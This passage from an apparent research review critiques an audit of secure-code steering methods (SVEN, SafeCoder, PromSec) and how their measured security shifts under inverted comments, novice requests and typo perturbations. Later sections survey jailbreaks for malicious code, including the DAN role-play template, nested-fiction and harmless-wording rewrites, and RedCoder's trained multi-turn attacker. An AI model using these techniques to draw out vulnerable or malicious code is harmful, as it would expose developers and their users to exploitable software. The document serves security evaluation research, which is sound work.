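The 13-point loss that Tessa and colleagues emphasise is the largest of the three. The secure prefix on CodeGen-6B lost only 3.8 points, which is within the rough margin for chance. But at every model size, security falls with the secure prefix and rises with the vulnerable one, and the gap between them shrinks by 38 to 52 per cent.

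A simple model can combine both explanations. Suppose the inverted comments multiply the strength of each prefix by *k* and also move the unsteered model's log-odds to a new value *b*. The audit has no results for the unsteered model, so the starting point has to come from He and Vechev, who measured 59.1 per cent for this CodeGen model on ordinary prompts, or 0.37 in log-odds. From there, the secure prefix adds 2.33 and the vulnerable prefix subtracts 0.98. After inversion,

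1.42 = b + 2.33k

−0.15 = b − 0.98k

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.57 = 3.31k, so *k* is about 0.47. This makes *b* about 0.32, which corresponds to a security rate of 58 per cent. On these assumptions, the comments hardly affected the unsteered model but roughly halved each prefix's strength.

Two equations with two unknowns always have a solution, so the fit itself is not evidence. However, *b* comes out very close to its starting value, which is informative. This also agrees with He and Vechev's finding that neither a comment declaring the code vulnerable nor one declaring it secure gave control over the unsteered model.

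The results for the other two sizes are harder to interpret. He and Vechev put the unsteered security rate of the CodeGen models at about 60 per cent. With that figure, *k* is about 0.6 for both sizes, and the unsteered rate after inversion would be 56 per cent for CodeGen-350M and 67 per cent for CodeGen-6B. A rate of 67 per cent would mean that comments against security made the largest model produce secure code more often. That is possible, since a comment about skipping a check still mentions the check, but the simple model may equally be wrong.

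Ceiling and floor effects could also produce this pattern. In SVEN's original tests, the secure prefix scored at or near 100 per cent on many scenarios, and the vulnerable prefix scored very low on several others. Scores near these limits have little room to move except towards the middle, so any alteration that disturbs the model's output, regardless of its content, would pull both averages that way. Testing a neutral comment of the same length would help to distinguish this effect from a real weakening of the prefix.

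Tessa and colleagues interpret the movement in both directions as a sign that SVEN's security mechanism is entangled with the content of the prompt. They also claim that SVEN and SafeCoder have learned correlations between wording and secure code rather than security principles. The first claim fits the results under any of the explanations above. The results don't establish the second, because a model could have learned a security principle and still follow a developer's instruction to ignore it.

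For someone deciding whether to use SVEN, the remaining rate of secure code matters as much as the drop. With hostile comments, the steered CodeGen-2B still wrote secure code 80.6 per cent of the time, about 21 points more than the unsteered model did with ordinary prompts. The two figures come from different studies, but both used the same model, the same prefixes and closely matched test conditions. SafeCoder's direction of movement can't be checked in a similar way, because SafeCoder has no deliberately vulnerable counterpart.

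### Why PromSec's score went up

PromSec started at 88 per cent, and all nine alterations raised its score. The smallest rise, to 90 per cent, came from novice-style comments and from added examples of input and output. Cue inversion raised the score to 95 per cent. The largest rise, to 98 per cent, came from 200 lines of unused code spread over several functions.

PromSec, unlike SVEN and SafeCoder, starts from a complete program that is already vulnerable. An inverted comment can cause a model to omit a check it would otherwise have written, but the program given to PromSec already lacks the check.

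Tessa and colleagues attribute the rise to PromSec's repair loop. They say a confusing or contradictory program triggers more rounds of repair, which give the system more chances to find and remove flaws. This explanation is incomplete because the loop ends early only when Bandit finds nothing. A program that still had flaws at the end of the baseline test had therefore already used all its rounds, and a harder input could not add more. Extra rounds would still help if the score comes from a fresh run of the finished prompt, since each round makes that prompt more detailed.

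Some of the alterations may have helped the model. The audit describes one as a hint towards insecure practice, but to produce it, GPT-4o was told to act as a security expert and add comments labelling every vulnerability in the program with its type, its CWE number and an input that would exploit it. A model that reads these comments before repairing the code has a list of what to fix. The score with them was 94 per cent.

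Chance could also explain part of the rise. PromSec uses a commercial model whose answers vary from run to run, and Tessa and colleagues took one generation per prompt. All nine comparisons share a single baseline, so an unusually low baseline score would make every alteration look beneficial. The nine altered scores average about 93 per cent. If the test set had 100 programs, as in PromSec's own main experiment, a system with a true rate of 93 per cent would score 88 or lower about once in twenty runs.

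The audit also cautions against relying on a Bandit score alone. A program can pass Bandit because it is secure, or because the repair removed the code Bandit flags along with the feature the developer wanted. When the audit later added unit tests, most of PromSec's programs failed them. The rise from 88 to 98 per cent is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although it shows that prompt text opposing security did not keep the flagged patterns in the code.

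### When one wrong letter removes a check

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, tested changes that carry no meaning, such as a typing error, whereas an inverted comment has a meaning that could explain its effect. They tested ordinary code models and no steered ones, so their results only suggest what may happen to steered models.

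The experiments altered prompts from CWEval, a benchmark that tests each program for both function and security, one token at a time. Each token had 18 variants. Six changed a single character to a random letter, six changed three characters, and six replaced the whole token with one that the model represents similarly. A Python prompt has about 100 tokens for Qwen3-Coder, so a single task has roughly 1,800 variants. The main experiments covered five programming languages and three models (CodeLlama-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen3-Coder-30B). All ran at temperature zero, so that the same prompt almost always gave the same program.

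In one Python task, DeepSeek-Coder had to write code that extracts the files in an archive to a given folder. An attacker can give files in such an archive names that lead outside the folder and overwrite other files. With the original prompt, the model included a check that each file would stay inside the folder. When a stray capital letter replaced the comma after "otherwise" in a sentence about error handling, the model left out the check. In a C++ task, the model's original code called a directory-listing program directly, which is safe. After a word near the end of a sentence in the prompt was garbled, the model's code instead pasted the user's text into a shell command, which lets an attacker add their own commands.

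Some changes made the code safer. For example, errors in the prompt's example ID, or in the words "user ID", led Qwen3-Coder to add a check on user IDs that it had left out of a Python function that builds a web address. Overall, the changes did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust of the three. Changes near the middle of the prompt did the most damage on average. At most positions, only a few of the 18 variants made any difference.

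One of the study's main measures can exaggerate these results. It is the share of weaknesses for which at least ten variants changed the outcome. Ten of 1,800 variants is about 0.6 per cent, so a weakness can count as affected even if nearly every typing error is harmless. In Python, the changes affected many types of weakness, but only a small fraction of variants had an effect on each. In Go, the changes affected fewer weaknesses, but more variants had an effect on each.

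Temperature zero could also make a model look more fragile than it is in normal use. The model always picks the most probable token, so when a safe and an unsafe continuation are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in probability reverses the result. With random sampling, the same shift would change the security rate only slightly. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.8, with ten programs per prompt and a statistical test corrected for the many comparisons. Similar numbers of weaknesses were affected. Two further models, gpt-oss-120B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, showed broadly comparable effects, and the larger one tended to be more fragile.

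The experiment shows that a prompt can cause a flaw without containing insecure advice. Some of the security loss that the audit found in SVEN and SafeCoder under rewritten comments may therefore have come from the change to the prompt itself, not from the advice in the comments. This would fit the way both SVEN prefixes moved towards the middle.

Sternfeld and colleagues also tested whether they could predict from a model's hidden states, before it wrote any code, if the program would both work and be secure. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was about 0.70, which is better than guessing but far too weak to rely on for a single program.

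The AUC depended on the type of flaw. It averaged 0.753 for nine flaws that are usually fixed by adding a step that checks or cleans the input, including SQL injection (0.780). It averaged 0.674 for nine others whose fix mostly involves choosing a safer value, such as a longer encryption key. The researchers sorted the flaws into these two groups by hand, but the exceptions support their interpretation. The highest AUC in the second group, 0.761, was for a flaw in the use of AES encryption that takes several statements to repair. The lowest in the first group, 0.640, was for an injection flaw whose repair changes only the text of a query and its arguments.

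Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model decides the overall structure of a function, including any input checks, before it starts writing, and chooses individual values only when it reaches them. If they are right, an inverted comment would make the model decide to omit the check on a customer's email address before it writes any code, but would make it choose a weak encryption key length only when it reaches that value.

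## How the choice of measure changes the result

In the first phase of their audit, Tessa and colleagues scored each of the three methods on its own test set with its own static analyser. In the second phase, they tested all three on CodeSecEval, a benchmark of Python tasks whose tests check both function and security. The third phase repeated the second with inverted comments and novice-style requests. The audit's rates are shares of the 670 expected files (67 prompts, ten samples each), so files that a model failed to produce still count in the total.

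CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the benchmark's unit tests each checked every file. The unit tests ran the code on ordinary inputs and on inputs an attacker might send.

### Four verdicts on the same code

With ordinary prompts, the four checks gave very different results.

| Share of expected files | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit finds no flaw | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
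| GPT-4o judges it secure | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passes all unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated one of PromSec's programs secure, although it crashes on the first test. The task was to write getRecord, a function that reads data from a web request. The request arrives as an object with a "form" attribute, but PromSec's code treats it as a dictionary and calls a method the object does not have. The program is useless, but the ratings are correct in a narrow sense because the code contains no injection or other recognisable security flaw.

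Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The upper figure is SafeCoder's 64.8 per cent divided by its 3.0 per cent. But CodeQL does not test whether a program works, so the ratio counts both crashes and missed vulnerabilities as CodeQL errors. The ratio is a fair warning against reading a security rate as the share of code that is both secure and usable, but it does not measure how often CodeQL is wrong.

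The audit's abstract also understates how often "secure" outputs do not work. It puts the share at 37 to 60 per cent, but those percentages are shares of all expected files, not of the files classed as secure. For SVEN, 46.0 per cent of expected files were broken and CodeQL flagged only 13.1 per cent, so at least 32.9 per cent were broken but passed CodeQL. At least half of the SVEN files that CodeQL classed as secure therefore did not run correctly, and the share could be as high as 69 per cent.

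### What the unit tests reject

A pass rate of 3 per cent may depend as much on the tests as on the model. In another of the audit's cases, PromSec had to write a function that creates an encryption key. It produced a working script that makes a 2,048-bit key, but did not put the code in a function with the required name. The program failed because the tests could not find that function, a problem a developer could fix in seconds.

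The login-token task described earlier also comes from CodeSecEval, and its test is stranger. According to its description, the function should decode the token and load it with pickle, but the test uses a token in a different format, JSON, with a signature to check. If someone has tampered with the token, the function must return one exact English sentence to pass. A function that instead raised AuthFail, an error already defined in the file, would fail.

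The audit used a 180-task version of CodeSecEval, which has since grown to 255 tasks. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests as a contract of explicit rejection, meaning that a program must respond to a dangerous input with an accepted type of error. The paper also reports results for models without security steering: CodeLlama-7B passed all the tests on 1.57 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5 on 22.36 per cent. SafeCoder's score of 3.0 per cent, from a different version of CodeLlama-7B and a different set of tasks, is therefore not evidence that steering ruined the model. The audit ran no unsteered model on CodeSecEval, so its second phase cannot support the claim that security methods "systematically compromise functionality".

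Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes functional tests that fail correct programs because they depend on values the task never states, some of which conflict with security requirements. It also describes the opposite error in two tasks, where the code did not run under the test but an AI judge read it and marked every security test as passed.

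### Did the rates collapse under attack?

According to the audit's abstract, secure-and-functional rates "collapse to 3 to 17%" under adversarial conditions. This combined rate is meant to count only files that pass all four checks.

| Method and prompt | Files produced | CodeQL | GPT-4o | Unit tests | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, ordinary | 79.4% | 66.3% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
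| SVEN, inverted | 63.0% | 61.0% | 9.3% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| SVEN, novice | 55.5% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| SafeCoder, ordinary | 73.4% | 64.8% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| SafeCoder, inverted | 77.8% | 71.8% | 9.4% | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| SafeCoder, novice | 45.7% | 37.3% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| PromSec, ordinary | 100% | 98.5% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 15.5% |
| PromSec, inverted | 100% | 99.4% | 26.7% | 3.1% | 17.6% |
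| PromSec, novice | 100% | 99.6% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 15.2% |

The combined rates were already between 7.0 and 15.5 per cent before any attack. Inverted comments raised two of them slightly and lowered the third by less than a percentage point. Novice-style requests roughly halved SVEN's rate, cut SafeCoder's by more than half and barely changed PromSec's. The new benchmark and the stricter measure, rather than the attacks, account for most of the drop from about 90 per cent in the first phase to single figures here.

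The combined rates are also inconsistent with the unit-test rates. A file that passes all four checks must have passed the unit tests, so the combined rate cannot be higher than the unit-test rate, yet it is higher in all nine rows. With ordinary prompts, SafeCoder's combined rate is 10.2 per cent, more than three times the 3.0 per cent of files that passed the unit tests.

The published combined rate appears to be the share of files that GPT-4o, CodeQL and Bandit all accepted, with the unit tests left out. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it is within 0.1 points of the GPT-4o rate in every row. For PromSec it is lower than the GPT-4o rate, as it would be if CodeQL or Bandit had rejected some of the files that GPT-4o accepted. In every row, the combined rate and the share that Tessa and colleagues list as vulnerable add up to the share of files produced, so no files are counted as having passed the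 analysers and then failed to run.

If so, the headline claim relies on the wrong column, and the unit-test results support it better. Under inversion, the share of files that passed every test fell by about three-quarters for both SVEN (from 5.8 to 1.3 per cent) and PromSec (from 13.3 to 3.1 per cent). SafeCoder's share fell only from 3.0 to 2.8 per cent, a difference of about one file in 670. With novice-style requests, the share fell by more than half for all three.

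These rates are based on few files, which come from even fewer prompts. SVEN's 5.8 per cent is about 39 files. Ten samples from the same prompt tend to be similar, especially at the audit's low temperature of 0.4, so those 39 files could come from as few as four prompts. If one prompt goes from ten passes to none, the rate falls by 1.5 points. Tessa and colleagues don't report intervals for these rates, and an interval that treated the 670 files as independent would be too narrow.

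### Where the lost files went

A fall in the unit-test rate also does not necessarily mean that a model wrote more vulnerable code. PromSec's pass rate fell by 10.2 points under inversion, while the share of its programs that did not run correctly rose by 10.8 points. The share that ran but failed a test hardly changed. The inverted comments seem to have made PromSec break more programs, without visibly increasing the number of working programs that an attacker could exploit.

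SVEN's loss took a different form, because the model produced fewer files. Without an attack it produced 79.4 per cent of the expected files, and CodeQL passed 66.3 per cent. Under inversion the two figures were 63.0 and 61.0 per cent. The choice of denominator decides whether this was a decline:

- per expected file: 66.3% → 61.0%
- per file produced: 66.3 / 79.4 = 83.5% → 61.0 / 63.0 = 96.8%

By the second calculation, comments that argued against security made SVEN's code look safer. The number of files that CodeQL passed fell from about 444 to 409, while the number it flagged fell from about 88 to 13. Perhaps SVEN wrote nothing for the prompts that would otherwise have led it to write a detectable flaw.

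The first phase also used CodeQL and inverted comments. It counted only valid programs, which is closer to the second calculation, and SVEN's security rate fell by 13 points. The same method, attack and analyser gave opposite results on two sets of tasks. The first set's result is easier to interpret, because that set mostly tested for flaws that SVEN had trained on and that its designers had checked CodeQL could detect. The second set, CodeSecEval, is a poor test of the same claim because CodeQL may not recognise many of its flaws.

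Missing files also account for much of the fall in the combined rate under novice-style requests. SafeCoder produced 45.7 per cent of the expected files for these requests, compared with 73.4 per cent for the ordinary prompts. The combined rate fell by half or more when missing files were counted, but by about a third for both SVEN and SafeCoder when measured per file produced. Tessa and colleagues were right to keep the missing files in the denominator, since an assistant that gives no answer to an innocent request has failed. But a blank answer contains no vulnerability, and a developer notices it at once.

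### Comparisons with the unsteered model

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, provide the comparison that the audit lacks. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and the constrained-decoding method CodeGuard+ to five or six models each, and measured security and function on the same programs, for both the steered and unsteered models. The tasks came from two Python benchmarks with more than 1,100 tasks each. BigCodeBench has its own unit tests, and for SecCodePLT they generated tests with a language model. They counted a program as secure only if the analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all found nothing. They did not attack the prompts, so their results concern any loss of function from steering, not its robustness.

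The pattern is clearest for PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the pairing its designers used. On BigCodeBench, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75.4 to 84.7 per cent but lowered the share that passed all the unit tests from 50.8 to 31.7 per cent. The secure-and-functional rate therefore fell from 32.2 to 24.5 per cent.

The final version of the study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), added significance tests. SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec significantly lowered the secure-and-functional rate for most of the models on BigCodeBench. On the extended SecCodePLT, only two of 21 comparisons had p-values clearly below the usual threshold of 0.05. The SecCodePLT tasks are so hard that GPT-4o without steering wrote secure, working code for only 4.0 per cent of them, which leaves little room for a method to lower the rate.

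Dai and colleagues also read the programs that had stopped working when they became "secure". With DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench, SVEN turned 69 working but vulnerable programs into broken ones with no detected flaw. In three-quarters of these, it left out the code that contained the flaw. PromSec did the same in 92 per cent of 63 cases. For one task, filling a folder with text files, CodeGuard+ left only the import lines and the function's header, so there was no flaw for an analyser to detect.

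Requiring a program to pass every test may seem harsh, since a developer can often fix a nearly correct one. For this reason Dai and colleagues proposed a softer score, SAFE. A program with a detected flaw scores zero, and any other program scores

(e^r − 1) / (e − 1)

where *r* is the share of unit tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38, and one that passes them all scores 1. For PromSec on GPT-4o with the extended SecCodePLT, the strict rate fell from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent while the SAFE score rose from 10.7 to 12.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, but someone who published only one of the two could have reported either a loss or a gain.

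*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same problem within individual prompts. It compared SVEN with the unsteered CodeGen on 33 prompts for flaws that SVEN had been trained on. On one prompt, SVEN's security rate was 100 per cent and CodeGen's was 22.8 per cent, but SVEN wrote code that was both secure and correct only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for CodeGen. On 11 of the 33 prompts, SVEN was at least as secure as CodeGen but produced secure and correct code less often. The largest loss, 74 points, was on a prompt about SQL injection, a flaw that SVEN appeared to have learned to avoid.

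Newer models may lose less functionality. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran PromSec on 140 CodeSecEval tasks, after retraining its repair network because the released code did not include a trained one. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the share of programs that passed the functional tests fell from 72.9 to 37.1 per cent. With the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, it fell only from 82.6 to 81.0 per cent. PromSec did not improve the secure-and-functional rate of either model.

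### How far to trust the judges

The reliability of a measure that requires several tools to agree depends on how accurate those tools are. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of SVEN's programs by hand and reported results for 42, of which 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL found 2 of the 21, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. They also used two AI models as judges. A Llama model flagged all 42 programs, and a Qwen model flagged 20 of the vulnerable programs and 18 of the 21 safe ones.

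Including the Llama judge in a combined rate would have made the rate zero for any method. The audit's combined rate depends heavily on GPT-4o, which rejected more than 70 per cent of SVEN's expected files with ordinary prompts. If GPT-4o over-reports as those two models did, the published rate is too low on that account. The rate also seems to leave out the unit tests, which would make it too high. Nobody can tell which error is larger without a hand-checked sample. Tessa and colleagues spot-checked some of GPT-4o's verdicts and recommend that others measure how accurate such a judge is.

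In the third phase, the attack's altered comments remain in the finished file, and one of them describes loading unverified data as a serious security risk. A judge that reads the whole file also reads these comments, which could change its verdict on the same code. Removing the comments before judging would avoid this.

*Position*, published in June 2026 by four of the audit's five authors, gives an example of analysers that disagree. SVEN's function for the login-token task loads attacker-controlled data with pickle. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged it, but CodeQL missed it because its tracking of the data failed inside a block of error-handling code. Tessa and colleagues also cite a drop in SVEN's score from 71.9 per cent for security alone to 29.1 per cent for security and function together. They expect that more analysers would lower the second figure further. An extra requirement can never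 raise the rate, but a tool can lower it by flagging safe code as well as by finding real flaws. They recommend requiring all the tools to agree when the stakes are high, and mention weighted voting as an alternative.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. For a different benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to label 50 programs as secure or not. The two agreed on only 33, and one was much stricter than the other. An AI judge's labels matched each engineer's slightly more often than the engineers' labels matched each other, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerability.

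In the same study, one analyser both guided the model and measured the result on that benchmark. The share of working programs without an alert rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in secure, working programs in only 2. On the CodeSecEval tasks, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6 per cent of the programs that worked but failed a security test. Some researchers still use an analyser as their main measure but describe it more cautiously than before. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), for example, presents its CodeQL rate as a proxy for security, not a guarantee.

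### What a robustness result has to report

An attack on the prompt can make a model write nothing, write broken code, or write working code with a security flaw. Tessa and colleagues count insecure code as a success for the attacker whether or not it works. This measure suits a test of whether a provider keeps its promise. But broken programs seldom reach users, while working ones with hidden flaws may, so the two need to be counted separately.

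Suppose a steered model answers 100 requests. With ordinary prompts it writes 40 programs that are secure and work, 20 that work but are vulnerable, and 40 that are broken or missing. After an attack the numbers are 30, 5 and 65. The secure-and-functional rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent, so the model is less useful. But the number of working, vulnerable programs falls from 20 to 5, so its users are less likely to release a flaw. Reporting only one of these rates would leave out one of the effects.

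The counts therefore have to place every expected output in exactly one group: missing, broken, working but vulnerable, or working and secure. This requires reporting functional and security test results separately, as CodeSecEval now does. The unsteered model's outputs have to be counted the same way, since otherwise failures caused by a hard benchmark look like damage from steering.

Researchers should calculate uncertainty over prompts, not files. Lunghi and colleagues paired each steered program with the unsteered program for the same task and tested how many pairs had changed. Pairing removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. An audit of prompt attacks could also pair the ordinary and altered versions of each prompt. Tessa and colleagues recommend reporting results for each type of flaw and each attack.

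For an attacker who wants exploitable software, the most informative number is how often a model writes working, secure code for the ordinary prompt and working, vulnerable code for the altered one. Nobody can calculate this rate from the audit's published percentages, because the unit-test results group programs that failed a functional test with those that failed a security test.

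## Role-play, personas and multi-turn pressure in red-team tests

No published study appears to have tested persona prompts on a model steered by a prefix, security fine-tuning or a decoding rule, and the audit by Tessa and colleagues included none. The evidence on role-play comes from unsteered models, so it can only suggest how SVEN or SafeCoder would respond. Some of it concerns flaws in code that models write for ordinary requests, and the rest concerns whether they refuse to write malware.

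### Personas and ordinary requests

If a model writes safer code when a prompt casts it as a security expert, it might write less safe code when cast as a careless programmer. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) tested the expert persona on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 150 Python tasks that often lead to insecure code. One prompt told the model to act as a software security expert and asked for secure code. Another asked for secure code without the persona, so comparing the two shows what the persona adds. The table gives the average number of weaknesses that Bandit found per valid program.

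| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Asks for secure code | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Asks for secure code, with expert persona | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Asks for secure code, then for a review and a revision | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The persona did not help. Bandit found 98 weaknesses in GPT-4's code with or without it. With GPT-3.5, the persona seemed to cancel the benefit of asking for secure code, though the difference between these two prompts was not statistically significant for any model. Asking GPT-4 to look for security problems in its first answer and then improve that answer worked far better.

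In *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect. They generated ten programs for each of 202 risky Python prompts and scanned them with CodeQL and Semgrep, another static analyser. When the prompts began with a sentence describing the model as a security-aware developer who avoids weaknesses, vulnerabilities fell by 47 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 56 per cent with GPT-4o, but the sentence did not help the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

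Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. The 56 per cent figure is relative to a prompt that says nothing about security. On the same comparison, the expert persona reduced GPT-4's weaknesses per program by 12 per cent. The remaining difference could come from the newer models, or from sampling, since Tony and colleagues took only one program per prompt at temperature zero. The wording also differs. "Avoids weaknesses" is as much an instruction as a description, so the improvement can't be attributed to the persona alone. A plain instruction can have a large effect by itself. Bruni and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 answered 100 questions about encryption. Asking for a secure solution in the prompt raised the number of answers without security violations from 3 to 42.

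Fewer alerts don't always mean more usable code, as the earlier PromSec results showed. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and compared 66 techniques on one current model, Gemma 4 31B. The security techniques reduced analyser alerts far more often than they raised the share of code that was both secure and functional. Kadam also compared prompts that ask for better code with simply sampling several programs and keeping the one with the best score, which was based largely on an analyser. With the same number of model calls, sampling matched or beat the prompts in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the ranking did not use.

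There is less evidence on prompts that make code less secure. Bruni and colleagues included a prompt that openly asks for a named vulnerability, but only to measure how many flaws their scanners could detect. The closest result to a test of a novice persona comes from *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), which reports that models wrote vulnerable code more often as everyday prompts became less clear, less complete and less consistent. The pattern held for Python and for Java and C/C++ versions of the same scenarios.

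Beginners often write vague requests, so a novice persona might lead to less secure code because the prompt leaves out details. An experimenter could separate the effect of the persona from that of the missing details by using the same complete specification in every trial and adding, in half of them, a sentence in which the user claims to be a beginner. The novice-style requests in the audit of SVEN and SafeCoder don't allow this comparison.

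### Role-play and requests for malware

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals, and some of the best-known jailbreaks use a persona. *RMCBench* (2024), an early test of whether models refuse to write malicious code, opens with an example in which ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 refused a plain request, while Llama 2 complied. The user eventually got the code from ChatGPT-4 with a template called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which has the model play an AI without rules.

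*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that 11 models refused only 28.71 per cent of the time across the benchmark's 473 prompts. They refused 40.36 per cent of requests written in ordinary language, but 11.52 per cent of requests that supplied code to work from. So the form of the request made a large difference even without a persona.

Outside programming, *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports that automatically evolved personas cut refusals by 50 to 70 per cent in three general-purpose models.

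*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison for code. Its benchmark, MalwareBench, contains 320 requests for malicious software, each rewritten with 11 jailbreak methods. The method closest to role-play is DeepInception, which places the request inside a story within a story. Another, called benign expression, replaces the most incriminating words with harmless ones, without a story. The table shows refusal rates for six of the 12 models that also received the plain requests, followed by the average for all 12.

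| Model | Plain request | Nested fiction | Harmless wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-70B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.3% | 56.6% | 50.1% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 70.3% | 69.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.8% | 63.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral Large | 32.2% | 13.7% | 17.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 61.1% | 52.4% | 34.1% |

The effect of fictional framing varied widely between models. It removed more than half of DeepSeek-R1's refusals, hardly changed o1-preview's, and made Llama-3-8B refuse more often. Harmless wording lowered the refusal rate of all 12 models.

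The average fall of about 9 points in refusal rate for nested fiction is uncertain. The refusal rates for plain requests are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests one verdict per request, while the other rates are averages over three AI judges. Across all the jailbreak prompts, one judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted 63.2 per cent of answers as refusals and another, Llama 3.3, counted 40.7 per cent, so a change of judge alone could produce a 9-point difference. The average also includes DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which all three judges found to have refused every nested-fiction prompt, possibly because of a technical fault or an outside filter. Without that model, the average fall is about 12 points.

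The comparison between fiction and harmless wording is firmer because the same judges scored both. Li and colleagues rated each answer from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (complete malicious code) and gave refusals zero. Across all 29 models in the main experiment, the average score was 1.34 for nested fiction and 2.25 for harmless wording. Dividing by the share of prompts answered gives averages without refusals of about 2.7 and 3.3. Harmless wording therefore produced more answers, as well as answers that were more useful to an attacker. Nested fiction may lead models to describe an attack instead of writing the code for it.

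But harmless wording can also change what the user is asking for. In one example from MalwareBench, a request to redirect a network's traffic to malicious websites becomes a request to redirect it to different websites. Network administrators do this for legitimate reasons, so a model that answers the second version has not clearly failed, and refusing it would frustrate many honest users. Some of this method's apparent success may come from turning malicious requests into ordinary ones.

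Young and Moody describe a similar pattern in CIRCLE, a benchmark of 1,260 prompts that ask a model to run code that exhausts a computer's memory, processor or disk. Each task has an openly malicious version and a plausibly innocent one, and models refused the innocent-sounding version much less often. They caution against comparing refusal rates across benchmarks, because none of the 13 prompt sets they reviewed came with a standard measure of how well human or AI raters agreed on what counts as a refusal.

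MalwareBench includes no models newer than early 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The difference in results between an obvious story and an ordinary-sounding request may last longer, because developers can train a model to recognise a famous persona, but it still has to help with legitimate network administration.

### RedCoder: an attacker trained to hold a conversation

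A user can also put pressure on a model over several messages, with or without a persona. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REDCODER*, built an automated attacker for this purpose. They began with a simulated contest between language models:

1. An attacker, GPT-4o, talked to a coding model for up to five turns and tried to obtain vulnerable code.
2. The coding model answered behind a guardrail, a second model that replaced any answer it judged unsafe with a refusal.
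3. Amazon CodeGuru, a commercial static analyser, checked the code from the whole conversation.
4. The attacker tried again with the result of the previous attempt in its prompt, for 20 rounds per task.
5. When a success followed a failure, another model compared the two conversations and wrote down the tactic that had made the difference.

The contest produced 2,098 successful conversations. Mo and colleagues used them to fine-tune the much smaller Llama-3-8B, which became the attacker in the main experiment. After each reply from the target, the system looks up the most similar moment in the earlier conversations and adds the matching tactic to the attacker's instructions.

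The RedCoder evaluation used 170 tasks covering 43 types of weakness. The vulnerability rate is the share of conversations in which at least one answer contains code that CodeGuru flags for any weakness. It ranged from 39.4 to 65.3 per cent for four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, and was 42.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 20 types of weakness that the attacker had not trained on, the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 65.0 per cent, almost the same as on the 170 tasks. Removing the collection of tactics lowered the rate only modestly, to 58.8 per cent.

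Some RedCoder tasks ask for a named vulnerability outright, and others describe an unsafe design, such as passing a user's text to the operating system without any checks. Because a person who sets such a task already wants the flaw, RedCoder mainly tests whether a model keeps to secure code under pressure from the person prompting it, rather than whether it fails on innocent requests.

The rates also need a fairer baseline. When Mo and colleagues gave the models the same tasks directly, without an attack, the vulnerability rates were between 9.4 and 23.5 per cent. But a direct request gets one answer, while a RedCoder conversation can contain five, any one of which can count as a success. If each answer had an independent chance *p* of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw in five answers would be

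1 − (1 − p)⁵

The last column below applies this formula to the direct rates.

| Model | Direct request | RedCoder | Five independent answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.4% | 39.4% | 39.0% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 23.5% | 61.2% | 73.8% |
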